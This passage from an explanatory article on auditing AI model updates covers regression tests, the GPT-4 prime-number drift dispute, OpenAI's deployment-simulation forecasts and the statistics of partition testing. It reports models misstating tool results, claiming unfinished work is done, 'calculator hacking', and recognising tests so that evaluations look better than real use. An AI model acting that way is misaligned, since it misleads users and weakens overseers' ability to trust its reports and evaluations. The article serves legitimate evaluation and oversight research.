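| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% → 63.4% | 13 of 52 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.4% → 76.8% | 7 of 52 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| First prompt change | 56.4% → 50.6% | 28 of 52 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Second prompt change | 37.8% → 62.4% | 12 of 60 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

CASPER beat a random order every time, but a random order is a weak baseline because it requires no runs of the new version. CASPER's four problems from each of 52 classes amount to 208 runs, over 40% of the benchmark. A fairer baseline would rank the classes by the change in failure rate in those same runs. The table also reports the best of 12 variants of the method for each update. With three problems per class, the worst variant scored 0.37 on the Claude update, lower than a random order.

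It is also unclear how many of the classes really got worse. Muse and colleagues counted a class as worse after any increase in failures, even one extra failure in a class of five. Their classes are especially prone to false alarms because the search gathers problems that the old version happened to solve. Suppose the old version solves each of ten problems in 95% of attempts, and solved all ten the first time. If it tried them again, it would fail at least one of them 40% of the time, and the class would appear to have got worse even though there had been no update. An auditor who builds classes from the old version's results should run that version again and compare the new version with the second run.

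### How a missing class reversed a conclusion

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. One test had 500 questions such as "Is 17077 a prime number?" In the first version of the paper, published in July, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. The GPT-4 result made headlines, including in Fortune, which rounded the figures to 98% and 2% (Confino, *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple...*, 2023).

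All 500 numbers were prime, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) repeated the test with 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes greater than 30, so that the models couldn't answer by looking at the last digit. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task and that only the default answer had changed.

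Chen and colleagues then revised their paper and added 500 composite numbers, drawn at random from those between 1,000 and 20,000. GPT-4's accuracy on all 1,000 numbers fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The separate scores for composites below are calculated from the published totals, assuming the March version's score on primes stayed the same.

| Numbers tested | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June |
|---|---|---|
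| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 composites | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All 1,000 | 84.0% | 51.1% |

An auditor who had tested only composites would have reported a large improvement. The overall result also depends heavily on the mix of primes and composites. Only about 11% of the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are prime, so on numbers drawn evenly from that range the March version would be right about 73% of the time and the June version about 89%. The apparent collapse would become an improvement, even though a program that always answered "composite" would also score 89%.

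Even "composite" is too broad a class. The March version got 70% of Chen and colleagues' composites right but almost none of Narayanan and Kapoor's. About two thirds of the composites in the range are divisible by 2 or 5, and Chen and colleagues note that the March version handled these correctly. A model that labelled these numbers composite and all others prime would get about the same score, although the match may be a coincidence. A better partition would have at least three classes, for primes, composites with an obvious factor, and composites without one.

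GPT-4's behaviour had still changed in a way that could matter to users. The prompt included an instruction to reason step by step. The March version's responses averaged 638 characters, while the June version's averaged 3.9 and were usually just the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this, but argued that even the March version did not really work through the problem, since it listed the possible divisors without trying them. Asking for steps nevertheless raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%, while the June version's stayed at 51%. In the revised paper, Chen and colleagues added a second task, counting the "happy" numbers in a short interval. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1.) GPT-4's accuracy on this task fell from 83.6% to 35.2%.

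Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, which it might still show with a different prompt, from its behaviour, which further training can easily change. A differential audit measures behaviour, so GPT-4's new response to "think step by step" counts as a change whether or not GPT-4 still had the capability. The test used only primes, so it could not show that GPT-4 had become worse at telling primes from composites.

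For a yes-or-no test, the correct answer should be one of the factors used to divide the inputs. The auditor can also calculate the score of a hypothetical version that always gives the same answer. Of the 1,000 website comments that Ma and colleagues used, 959 were non-toxic, so a filter that never flagged anything would have been 95.9% accurate. None of their 20 combinations of model and prompt was that accurate.

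## Drawing realistic inputs from past use

Once the classes are settled, the auditor can fill them with inputs written by hand, recorded inputs that have caused trouble before, or a random sample of what people have sent to the system.

Hand-written inputs show how a version behaves in situations the auditor has thought of. If no customer has ever asked the shop's assistant for an employee's home address, someone has to write that request to find out how the new version would respond. The result doesn't show how often customers will make such a request, and a model may recognise an invented request as a test.

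Adversarially selected inputs, which are chosen because models tend to fail on them, show whether known failures persist. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the safety testing of a new model, includes scores on "challenging prompts" taken from real conversations that existing models handled badly. It warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. For example, according to figures in Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, GPT-5.1 broke the rules on harassment in 29.4% of its replies to the challenging prompts for that category, but in only about 0.07% of its replies in ordinary ChatGPT use.

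Selecting for failure also biases a comparison between versions. If an auditor keeps only inputs that the old version got wrong, none of them can be negative flips, so the new version can only look equal or better. A small, concentrated set is sensitive to grading mistakes. On the challenging prompts about hate, the share of acceptable replies fell from 94.3% for GPT-5.4 to 86.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate hateful text, and its rules allow such translation.

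A random sample of recorded inputs shows how often a behaviour is likely to occur in use. Replay means feeding such recordings to a new version and collecting its next output. Replaying the same recordings through both versions prevents the auditor from mistaking a shift in users' requests for a change in the system. Replay is poor at detecting rare failures, which need very large samples, and at testing requests that nobody has made yet. An audit can use invented, selected and random inputs, but should report the results for each separately, because a pooled error rate would not describe any real group of users.

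### From recorded conversations to a forecast

In June 2026, OpenAI published a form of replay called Deployment Simulation. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the model now in use. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest. What remains is the prefix.
2. Have the new model write the next reply to each prefix, in an environment as close as possible to the live product.
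3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Add any such kinds to the list of tracked behaviours, then freeze the grader for each one. (A grader here is a model with fixed instructions for labelling replies.) The share of simulated replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same frozen graders on real conversations with the new model. Check whether the list missed anything important, whether each behaviour became more or less common as predicted, and how close the forecast rates were.

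The researchers write X → Y for a simulation in which model X replies to prefixes from conversations with model Y. They use the rate of behaviour c in that simulation, r_c(X → Y), to forecast r_c(X), the rate once X is in use. The earlier replies in each prefix are still Y's, so the simulation covers only X's first reply after taking over. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in preliminary experiments, though errors can accumulate when a system acts over many steps.

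Freezing the graders matters because a rate depends on what the grader counts as the behaviour. If someone rewrote a grader's instructions between the forecast and the check, the rate could change even though the model's behaviour had not.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. About 700,000 of these were with GPT-5.4. OpenAI removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and traffic from outside software that calls the models directly, so the forecasts describe only part of OpenAI's traffic.

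The researchers tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven concern unsafe content, such as sexual material or encouragement of delusions. The other nine include inventing facts, claiming that unfinished work is done, and reporting tool results that do not exist. GPT-5 Thinking graded the last reply in every conversation, real or simulated.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with challenging prompts on nine kinds of unsafe content over three updates, for 27 cases in total. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of these, and the challenging prompts did so in seven.

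Three of the six misses for the challenging prompts were ties on extremism. No model had replied unsafely to those prompts, so they gave no prediction. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right for nine of the ten large changes and the challenging prompts for seven. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the challenging prompts nine times, about what chance would give. Only four of the 13 large changes came with GPT-5.4, and the researchers made their predictions for the earlier updates retrospectively.

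Forecasting the rate itself is harder. The researchers measure error as the larger of the forecast and real rates divided by the smaller, so a forecast of 5 or 20 cases per 100,000 replies is wrong by a factor of 2 if the real rate is 10. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The rates below are per 100,000 replies and cover some of the 20 behaviours.

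| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast predicted the threefold rise in false statements about tools almost exactly. It did worst on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The real rate was 21 times the forecast, whereas assuming that GPT-5.4 would do this as often as GPT-5.2 had would have been off by a factor of only 3.2.

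Before looking at the results, the researchers had registered the claim that their forecasts would beat this assumption of unchanged rates. The data did not support it. They scored each forecast p with the negative log-likelihood per reply,

−(1/N) × [K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)],

where N is the number of real replies sampled after release and K is how many showed the behaviour. Lower is better, and the score is lowest when p equals K/N. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average. To get a p-value, the researchers took the 20 differences in score and flipped their signs in every possible combination. In 66% of the combinations, the average favoured the simulation at least as much as it did in reality.

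Common behaviours have the most weight in this score. The simulation lost about as much on fabricated facts as it gained on false statements about tools, and calculator hacking made the next largest difference. These three of the 20 behaviours therefore largely determined the outcome.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed more. Its forecast was closer than the old rate to the new rate for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the other nine. This comparison favours the simulation, because the old rate is off by at least that factor for every behaviour in the first group. Nobody knows before release which behaviours will be in that group.

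Across all 60 forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the correlation between predicted and real rates, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.91. Some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every version, so even a forecast of no change can correlate strongly with the real rates. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates.

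The researchers had also preregistered the claim that the simulation would forecast rates better than challenging prompts. It did so for six of nine behaviours (p = 0.047), but they do not treat this as confirmation because they corrected an error in the challenging-prompt forecasts after seeing the results. Those forecasts were also fragile because each relied on a line fitted to only three earlier models. For help with non-violent wrongdoing, this led to a forecast of 0.7 cases when the real rate was 11.4.

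Williams and colleagues first registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, they improved their software, registered new forecasts on 20 April, and first looked at the outcomes the next day. They therefore completed the final forecasts before seeing the outcomes but after the release, which made the registration less strict than if they had finished before it. They also disclose two later corrections, both of which made their method look worse.

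The automatic search for new misbehaviour would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, in a simulation of that model before release. The researchers know of no other significant new kind of misalignment in the ChatGPT conversations they studied, and they describe this as limited evidence that the search is sensitive. OpenAI does not expect the method, at the scale it used, to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

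### Separating a bad simulation from a change in use

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one. A customer who asks the shop's assistant "Where is my parcel?" on Monday may get the answer "in Leeds". If the auditor replays the question on Friday, the order database will list the parcel as delivered, so the reply will change even if the assistant hasn't. A forecast can also be wrong because users send the new version different requests, or because its replies lead conversations in a different direction.

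Williams and colleagues separated these sources of error with three comparisons:

- To measure the effect of the environment, they compared the simulation 5.4 → 5.4 with GPT-5.4's real rate. The model and the mix of conversations are the same, so a gap larger than chance points to the simulated environment.
- To measure the effect of the conversations, they compared 5.4 → 5.2 with 5.4 → 5.4. The model and the environment are the same, and only the source of the prefixes differs.
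- To measure the whole error, they compared 5.4 → 5.2, the actual forecast, with GPT-5.4's real rate.

As ratios, the first two multiply to give the third:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)].

An accurate forecast doesn't prove that the simulation is faithful, because errors can cancel out. If a faulty environment halves the rate and outdated prefixes double it, the forecast will be right by luck.

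The environment caused most of the largest errors, including most of the error on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was sampling software that differed from the live product's, a difference they say they have since fixed.

This full split is possible only after release, because it requires conversations with the new model. Before release, an auditor can still run the old version on its own prefixes and compare the result with its recorded behaviour. This same-version comparison would have revealed a problem with harassment. The simulation of GPT-5.2 produced 37.6 cases per 100,000 replies, while the real rate was 56.0. The published figures show that correcting the new version's forecasts by the ratio of real to simulated rates is unreliable. The correction would have raised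 the GPT-5.4 harassment forecast from 36.5 to about 54, much closer to the real 63.4. Applied to all nine kinds of unsafe content, however, it would have improved four forecasts, worsened four and left one about the same.

A safer course is to replay the prefixes through both versions and compare the two simulations. If the environment distorts both in the same way, the distortion largely cancels out. An auditor who compares the new version's simulated replies with the old version's recorded ones will mistake distortions from the environment for changes in the system. Running both versions offers less protection when a fault affects one version more than the other. A broken search tool, for example, would have a larger effect on the version that searches more.

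OpenAI adopted this approach for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released in July 2026. It ran both Sol and GPT-5.5 on past conversations with GPT-5.5. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% of replies with GPT-5.5 to 0.07% with Sol, and disallowed responses about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. These were the only statistically significant changes, but the test used a threshold of 0.1 without correcting for the number of categories, so either could be a false alarm. In the same-version comparison, GPT-5.5's simulated rates differed from its real rates by a median factor of 1.2.

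Use of a product also shifts from week to week. Williams and colleagues found that a behaviour's rate typically varied more while a single model was in use than it changed from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of the weekly variation. An auditor who compared last month's rate under the old version with this month's under the new one could easily mistake such drift for an effect of the new version. The researchers had sampled prefixes from long periods, and concluded that the most recent conversations would probably have worked better.

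### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

A model may behave better when it recognises a test than it does in real use. In a differential audit, the two versions may recognise tests at different rates. If the new version recognises a test that the old one treated as a real request, the audit may show an improvement that does not carry over to real use.

In an example from the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the rate of evaluation awareness rose during a single training run from 2% in an early version of the model to 20.6% in a late one. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, referred much more often in its reasoning to being evaluated than GPT-5.6 Sol did. The independent evaluator Apollo Research concluded that this made its tests of Astra less useful.

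Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They gave complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test. They also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for statements that somebody was testing its alignment. Finally, they searched for "metagaming", any reasoning about how the model will be graded or monitored.

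| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covert pursuit of the model's own aims) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (cheating to earn a high score) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench (software repairs) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
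| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

The copy of GPT-5.2 mostly recognised tests by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mislabelled as tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

All three rates were lower in the simulation than in real use. A reply under the forum post for *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* offers an explanation. Models sometimes suspect a test when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, and such events may be less common in a simulation.

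Similar rates do not prove that a model cannot tell a replay from the original. For the chat data, the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to spot tests rather than to tell replays from originals, which made it easier for the model to be equally wrong about both. Searching the chain of thought also misses any awareness that the model does not write down. Even so, the results strongly favour replay over the other tests in the table, and OpenAI again found very little metagaming in its simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol.

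### Replaying tasks that use tools

An agent such as Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, may call tools hundreds of times in one task. It reads files, runs commands and contacts other services, and each result affects what it does next. To replay the task exactly, an auditor would have to restore every system the agent used to its earlier state. If an unreleased model were given access to the live systems instead, it could delete data or leak secrets during the test.

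Williams and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.4, stand in for the tools. When the agent issues a command, this simulator writes the result that the real tool would probably have returned. The researchers gave it four aids:

- the record of the original task, so that it can return the same result for the same command, including any errors that occurred
- a copy of the program code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container where the simulator can run commands that need no outside connection
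- a searchable collection of tool calls and results from other tasks
- read-only access to network services.

They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex and for which the full state of the code was available. A judge based on GPT-5.4 was given the shared beginning of a task and two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending in 11.6% of cases without the four aids and in 49.5% with all four, where guessing would give 50%.

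The judge could not find the difference, but a stronger model, or an engineer who knew the code, might. The researchers acknowledge that the record of the original task helps least when the new version takes a very different path from the old one. The simulator is therefore least reliable on the tasks where behaviour changed most, which is a drawback for a differential audit.

As a further check, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself and got rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones. When they replayed the tasks with GPT-5.5, it misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. OpenAI later replayed more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

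### What an outside auditor can do

OpenAI researchers tested Deployment Simulation on the company's own models. OpenAI also supplied the conversations, the graders and the real rates used to check the forecasts. Outsiders can read the registered forecasts but cannot rerun the part of the study that used private conversations.

WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, can partly substitute for recent private data. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons.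 That is better than chance, but a prediction for any single behaviour will be wrong more than a third of the time.

Outsiders usually cannot read a model's full chain of thought either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on the misalignment categories from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference was not statistically significant. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, which makes sense because the model's reasoning reveals the uncertainty it is hiding.

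WildChat is much less useful for behaviours involving tools and long tasks. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, raw errors for six such categories were on average about 37 times as large as for the rest, although a few behaviours that hardly occur in WildChat may dominate that average. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Still, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat at about the same rate as in real use, so old conversations can bring out a failure that did not exist when people wrote them.

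Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 Thinking look for any misaligned behaviour in the replies. For the 11 models that also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating test conversations, the WildChat ranking matched Petri's almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.973. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure why. WildChat may pick up a general tendency that also governs high-stakes behaviour, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as inventing facts. They concede that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge, o3, gave nearly the same ranking, but it is also an OpenAI model.

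An outside auditor with no private data can therefore run both versions on the same few thousand WildChat prefixes, score the responses with the same frozen graders, and look for large changes in ordinary chat behaviour. The auditor should treat the rates as rough and not conclude from a clean result that an agent is safe with tools.

A business that has built its own product on a hosted model, such as a shop with an AI assistant, can use its own records. If its customers' privacy terms permit it, the shop can replay last month's conversations through the old and new versions, with a frozen copy of its order database. Those conversations represent the shop's customers far better than WildChat does, and better than OpenAI's forecasts, which leave out traffic from outside software such as the shop's assistant.

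Anyone judging a developer's forecasts can ask for the number of replies behind each rate, the result of running the old version on its own conversations, and the real rates after release. The real rates may be missing even when the developer intends to publish them. After releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI changed its simulation software so much that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for that model. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping the original software and graders until the check is complete.

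## Sharing the test budget among classes, and what sampling guarantees

An auditor who has a set of classes and a supply of inputs must decide how many tests to spend on each class. In each test, the auditor draws a new input, runs each version on it once, and has the judge decide whether the outputs differ. Let p_i be the weight of class i, meaning its share of the usage distribution, and let θ_i be its difference rate. The difference rate over all use is

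θ = Σ_i p_i θ_i.

An auditor who ignores the classes and draws n inputs at random from real use will see at least one difference with probability

1 − (1 − θ)^n,

because each test misses with probability 1 − θ. An auditor who draws n_i inputs from each class i, for the same total of n, will see at least one with probability

1 − Π_i (1 − θ_i)^(n_i),

where Π stands for the product over all classes.

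Both formulas are useful only when the judge looks for a difference that almost never appears in the same-version comparison, such as one version disclosing another customer's address. For differences that also occur by chance, like those on the borderline question discussed earlier, the auditor has to compare rates.

### The dispute over partition testing

Software testers spent years arguing about which of these two probabilities is higher, using the same formulas with "failure" in place of "difference". Testing every class seems better, because it uses what the tester knows about the program and leaves no feature out. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) traces the dispute to two books from the late 1970s. One called random testing probably the poorest method of all, and the other recommended it for a program's final tests.

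Duran and Ntafos (1984) compared random testing with testing by class in simulations and found that random testing could often be more cost-effective. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, found this so counterintuitive that they repeated the simulations with many variations. In the original set-up, each class had a 2% chance of failing on nearly all of its inputs, and otherwise failed on fewer than 5% of them. One test in each of 25 classes did only slightly better than 25 random tests, and 32 random tests were enough to close the gap. In all the variations on this set-up, random testing was at least 80% as effective as testing by class.

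Hamlet and Taylor found that the advantage of testing by class came from testing failure-prone inputs more often than random sampling would. Making the classes more uniform hardly helped, although testers had assumed that classes work because their members behave alike. When Hamlet and Taylor made the failure-prone classes rarer in use, testing by class found a failure in 71% of cases and random testing in 48%. If all classes are equally common, the advantage is limited even in an ideal case. Suppose there are 100 classes and the program fails on every input in one of them and nowhere else. One test per class is certain to find the failure, and 100 random tests will find it with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%.

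Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, used mathematical analysis instead of simulation. They showed that testing by class can also be much worse than random testing if the failures are spread thinly over large classes that get few tests. Testing by class is never worse if all classes are the same size and get the same number of tests, but few useful partitions have classes of equal size. Chen and Yu (1994), in *On the relationship between partition and random testing*, removed the equal-size requirement by making the number of tests in each class proportional to its size.

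### Why proportional allocation is never worse than random sampling

Under proportional allocation, class i gets n_i = n p_i tests. The probability that every test misses is

Π_i (1 − θ_i)^(n p_i) = [Π_i (1 − θ_i)^(p_i)]^n.

The expression in square brackets is a weighted geometric mean of the numbers 1 − θ_i. A weighted geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean with the same weights, so

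Π_i (1 − θ_i)^(p_i) ≤ Σ_i p_i (1 − θ_i) = 1 − θ.

Raising both sides to the power n shows that proportional allocation misses with probability at most (1 − θ)^n, the probability for random sampling. The two probabilities are equal only if every class has the same difference rate. The proof holds for any choice of classes, so even a useless partition makes a miss no more likely than it is under random sampling.

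Proportional allocation is also the only rule with this guarantee, because any other rule gives some class less than its share of the tests. If all the differences are in that class and are rare, random sampling is more likely to find one than that rule is.

A class's exact share of the tests, n p_i, is seldom a whole number. Chen, Tse and Yu recommend giving each class one test and then repeatedly adding a test to the class with the fewest tests relative to its weight. With 20 tests and weights of 62%, 27%, 8% and 3%, the exact shares would be 12.4, 5.4, 1.6 and 0.6 tests, and this procedure gives 12, 5, 2 and 1. Rounding this way makes the guarantee approximate, but every class gets at least one test. A random sample of 500 tests would miss a class with 0.1% of use 61% of the time.

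The proof requires only that the tests are independent and that every test in class i has the same probability θ_i of showing a difference. The classical theory also assumes that each input either causes a failure or does not, so that θ_i is the proportion of failing inputs in the class, but the proof doesn't need this assumption. With a language model, the judge may report a difference on input x in some runs and not in others. If d(x) is the probability that it does, then θ_i is the average of d(x) over inputs drawn from the class, and the same proof applies. *PSALM* (Zhou, Poon and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar extension for tests that check relations between several outputs, where each starting input exposes a defect only with some probability.

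An audit can easily violate the two conditions. Suppose the versions differ on 2% of the prompts in a class, and always differ on those. An auditor who runs 50 prompts ten times each has 500 results, but the chance of including at least one affected prompt is only 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%. With 500 different prompts it would be over 99.99%. Tests also stop being independent if the assistant remembers earlier conversations, and the rates are not fixed if the provider replaces the model halfway through.

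### A worked example

Suppose one class makes up 90% of use and the other 10%, the overall difference rate is 0.2%, and the auditor can run 500 tests. If all the differences are in the small class, its rate is 0.2%/0.1 = 2%. If they are all in the large class, its rate is 0.2%/0.9 ≈ 0.22%. The table gives the probability of seeing at least one difference.

| Tests in large class / small class | Differences only in small class | Differences only in large class |
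|---|---|---|
| Random sample of 500 | 0.632 | 0.632 |
| 450 / 50 (proportional) | 0.636 | 0.633 |
| 400 / 100 | 0.867 | 0.589 |
| 250 / 250 (equal) | 0.994 | 0.427 |

Proportional allocation is safe, but it gains almost nothing here. An equal split makes detection nearly certain if the differences are in the small class, but less likely than not if they are in the large one. Proportional allocation can gain more when there are many classes. Chen, Tse and Yu report a trial on published programs with deliberately inserted errors, in which the testers divided the inputs into as many equal classes as they had tests. This method did about 7.5% better than random testing on average, and 27% better at most.

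Chen, Tse and Yu recommend proportional allocation for testers who know nothing about where the failures are, but say it is not the best rule in general. Nair, James and colleagues (1998), in *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies*, also dispute the earlier conclusion that classes are of little use. An auditor comparing two versions usually knows something about where failures are likely to be. For example, most of the negative flips that Ma and colleagues found on GitHub were in toxic discussions. Hamlet and Taylor proposed "suspicion testing", in which testers concentrate on parts of a program that an inexperienced programmer wrote, that somebody changed late, that have failed before, or that make a developer uneasy. In an audit, the equivalents are the classes the update was meant to affect, their close neighbours, and classes that earlier updates damaged.

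A suspicion can be wrong, so the auditor should not leave too few tests for the other classes. In the example, moving 50 tests from the large class to the small one raises the chance of detection by 23 percentage points if the suspicion is right and lowers it by about 4 points if it is wrong.

### What a clean result proves

If n tests show no difference, the rate may still be above zero. Two versions with difference rate θ produce a clean result with probability (1 − θ)^n. The auditor can rule out every θ for which this probability is below some small α, which leaves

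θ ≤ 1 − α^(1/n) ≈ −ln(α)/n.

For α = 0.05, or 95% confidence, −ln(α) is almost 3, so the bound is about 3/n. After 500 clean tests, the auditor can say that the difference rate is probably no higher than 0.6%. At the example's rate of 0.2%, which is well within that limit, a random sample of 500 would show no differences 37% of the time.

The bound also holds under proportional allocation, since a clean result is then no more likely than with random sampling. Other allocations weaken it. If the auditor splits the 500 tests equally between the two classes, the large class gets 250, and a clean result bounds its rate at about 1.2%. Because this class makes up 90% of use, the overall rate could be as high as 1.1%.

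Showing that a rate is low takes a very large sample. To show with 95% confidence that it is below one in a thousand, an auditor needs about 3,000 clean tests. Hamlet and Taylor calculate that showing a failure rate below one in a million, at 99% confidence, takes about 4.6 million. One clean test in each of 100 classes shows only that the rate is below about 1 in 25, and they argue that no clever choice of classes can make up for a gap that large. Such large samples are practical only if a machine can judge the results. Hamlet and Taylor note that an old system about to be replaced can provide the reference, as it does in a differential audit.

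The bound applies to the rate of differences that the judge reports. If the judge catches 80% of real differences, the bound on their actual rate is 3/(0.8n), or 0.75% after 500 tests with no reported difference. Tests that developers used while correcting the new version shouldn't count towards n, because the developers kept working until those tests passed.

An auditor also has to report where the versions differ, and bounding each class separately takes many tests. If the auditor divides 500 tests equally among 20 classes, each class gets 25, and finding no differences in a class limits its rate only to about 11%. Reporting 20 such bounds also raises the risk that at least one is false. If every class had a rate just above 11%, each would have a 5% chance of showing no differences, and the chance that at least one of them did would be 64%. To keep the risk of any false bound at 5%, the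 auditor can divide α by 20. Since −ln(0.05/20) is about 6, the bound for each class becomes roughly 6/n_i, where n_i is the number of tests in that class. For 25 tests the exact figure is 21%.

To show that every one of the 20 classes has a rate below 1%, the auditor needs 597 clean tests in each, or nearly 12,000 in total. Showing the same for the overall rate takes 299. Hamlet and Taylor described a similar effect in their own model as "divide and founder". An auditor can avoid the correction by deciding beforehand to report bounds only if all 20 classes come out clean. The bound for each class can then be 3/n_i, because if any class had a rate above its bound, a completely clean audit would have a probability below 5%.

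### Testing risky classes more heavily

An auditor who gives risky classes more than their share of tests can no longer read the overall difference rate directly from the results. Suppose the auditor of the two-class system runs 250 tests in each class and finds one difference in the large class and ten in the small one. The pooled rate is 11/500, or 2.2%, but half of those tests came from a class that makes up only a tenth of use. To correct for this, the auditor multiplies each class's observed rate by its weight:

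estimated θ = Σ_i p_i (k_i / n_i),

where k_i is the number of differences in class i. This gives 0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 4% = 0.76%, about a third of the pooled figure.

Reweighting corrects the bias but doesn't restore the precision lost when a class has few tests relative to its weight. In this example, one more difference in the large class would raise the overall estimate by 0.36 percentage points, while one more in the small class would raise it by 0.04. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether the auditor happened to find zero, one or two differences in the large class. If a class has no tests, the auditor can't estimate the overall rate, unless the class's weight is so small that the auditor can assume the two versions differ on every input in it.

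The auditor also has to know the weights, which are unknown for some test sets. There are no published figures for the share of ordinary use that each of OpenAI's challenging prompts represents, so reweighting cannot turn the error rates on those prompts into a rate for ordinary use. An auditor who wants to reweight should assign a random sample of recorded inputs to classes, estimate the weights from that sample, and then draw extra inputs at random within the risky classes.

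How far to oversample depends on how much harm a difference would do. Let c_i be the harm from one such difference in class i. After a clean result, the class could still contribute average harm of up to about c_i p_i × 3/n_i per request. The auditor gets the lowest limit on the total by making this quantity equal for all classes, so n_i should be proportional to c_i p_i. Chen, Tse and Yu attribute this rule to Tsoukalas, Duran and Ntafos, who derived it in 1993. If the small class concerns account security and a mistake there does 20 times as much harm as one elsewhere, the products are 0.9 and 2, so the small class should get 345 of the 500 tests. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the rule reduces to proportional allocation.

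### Estimating the chance of a new kind of difference

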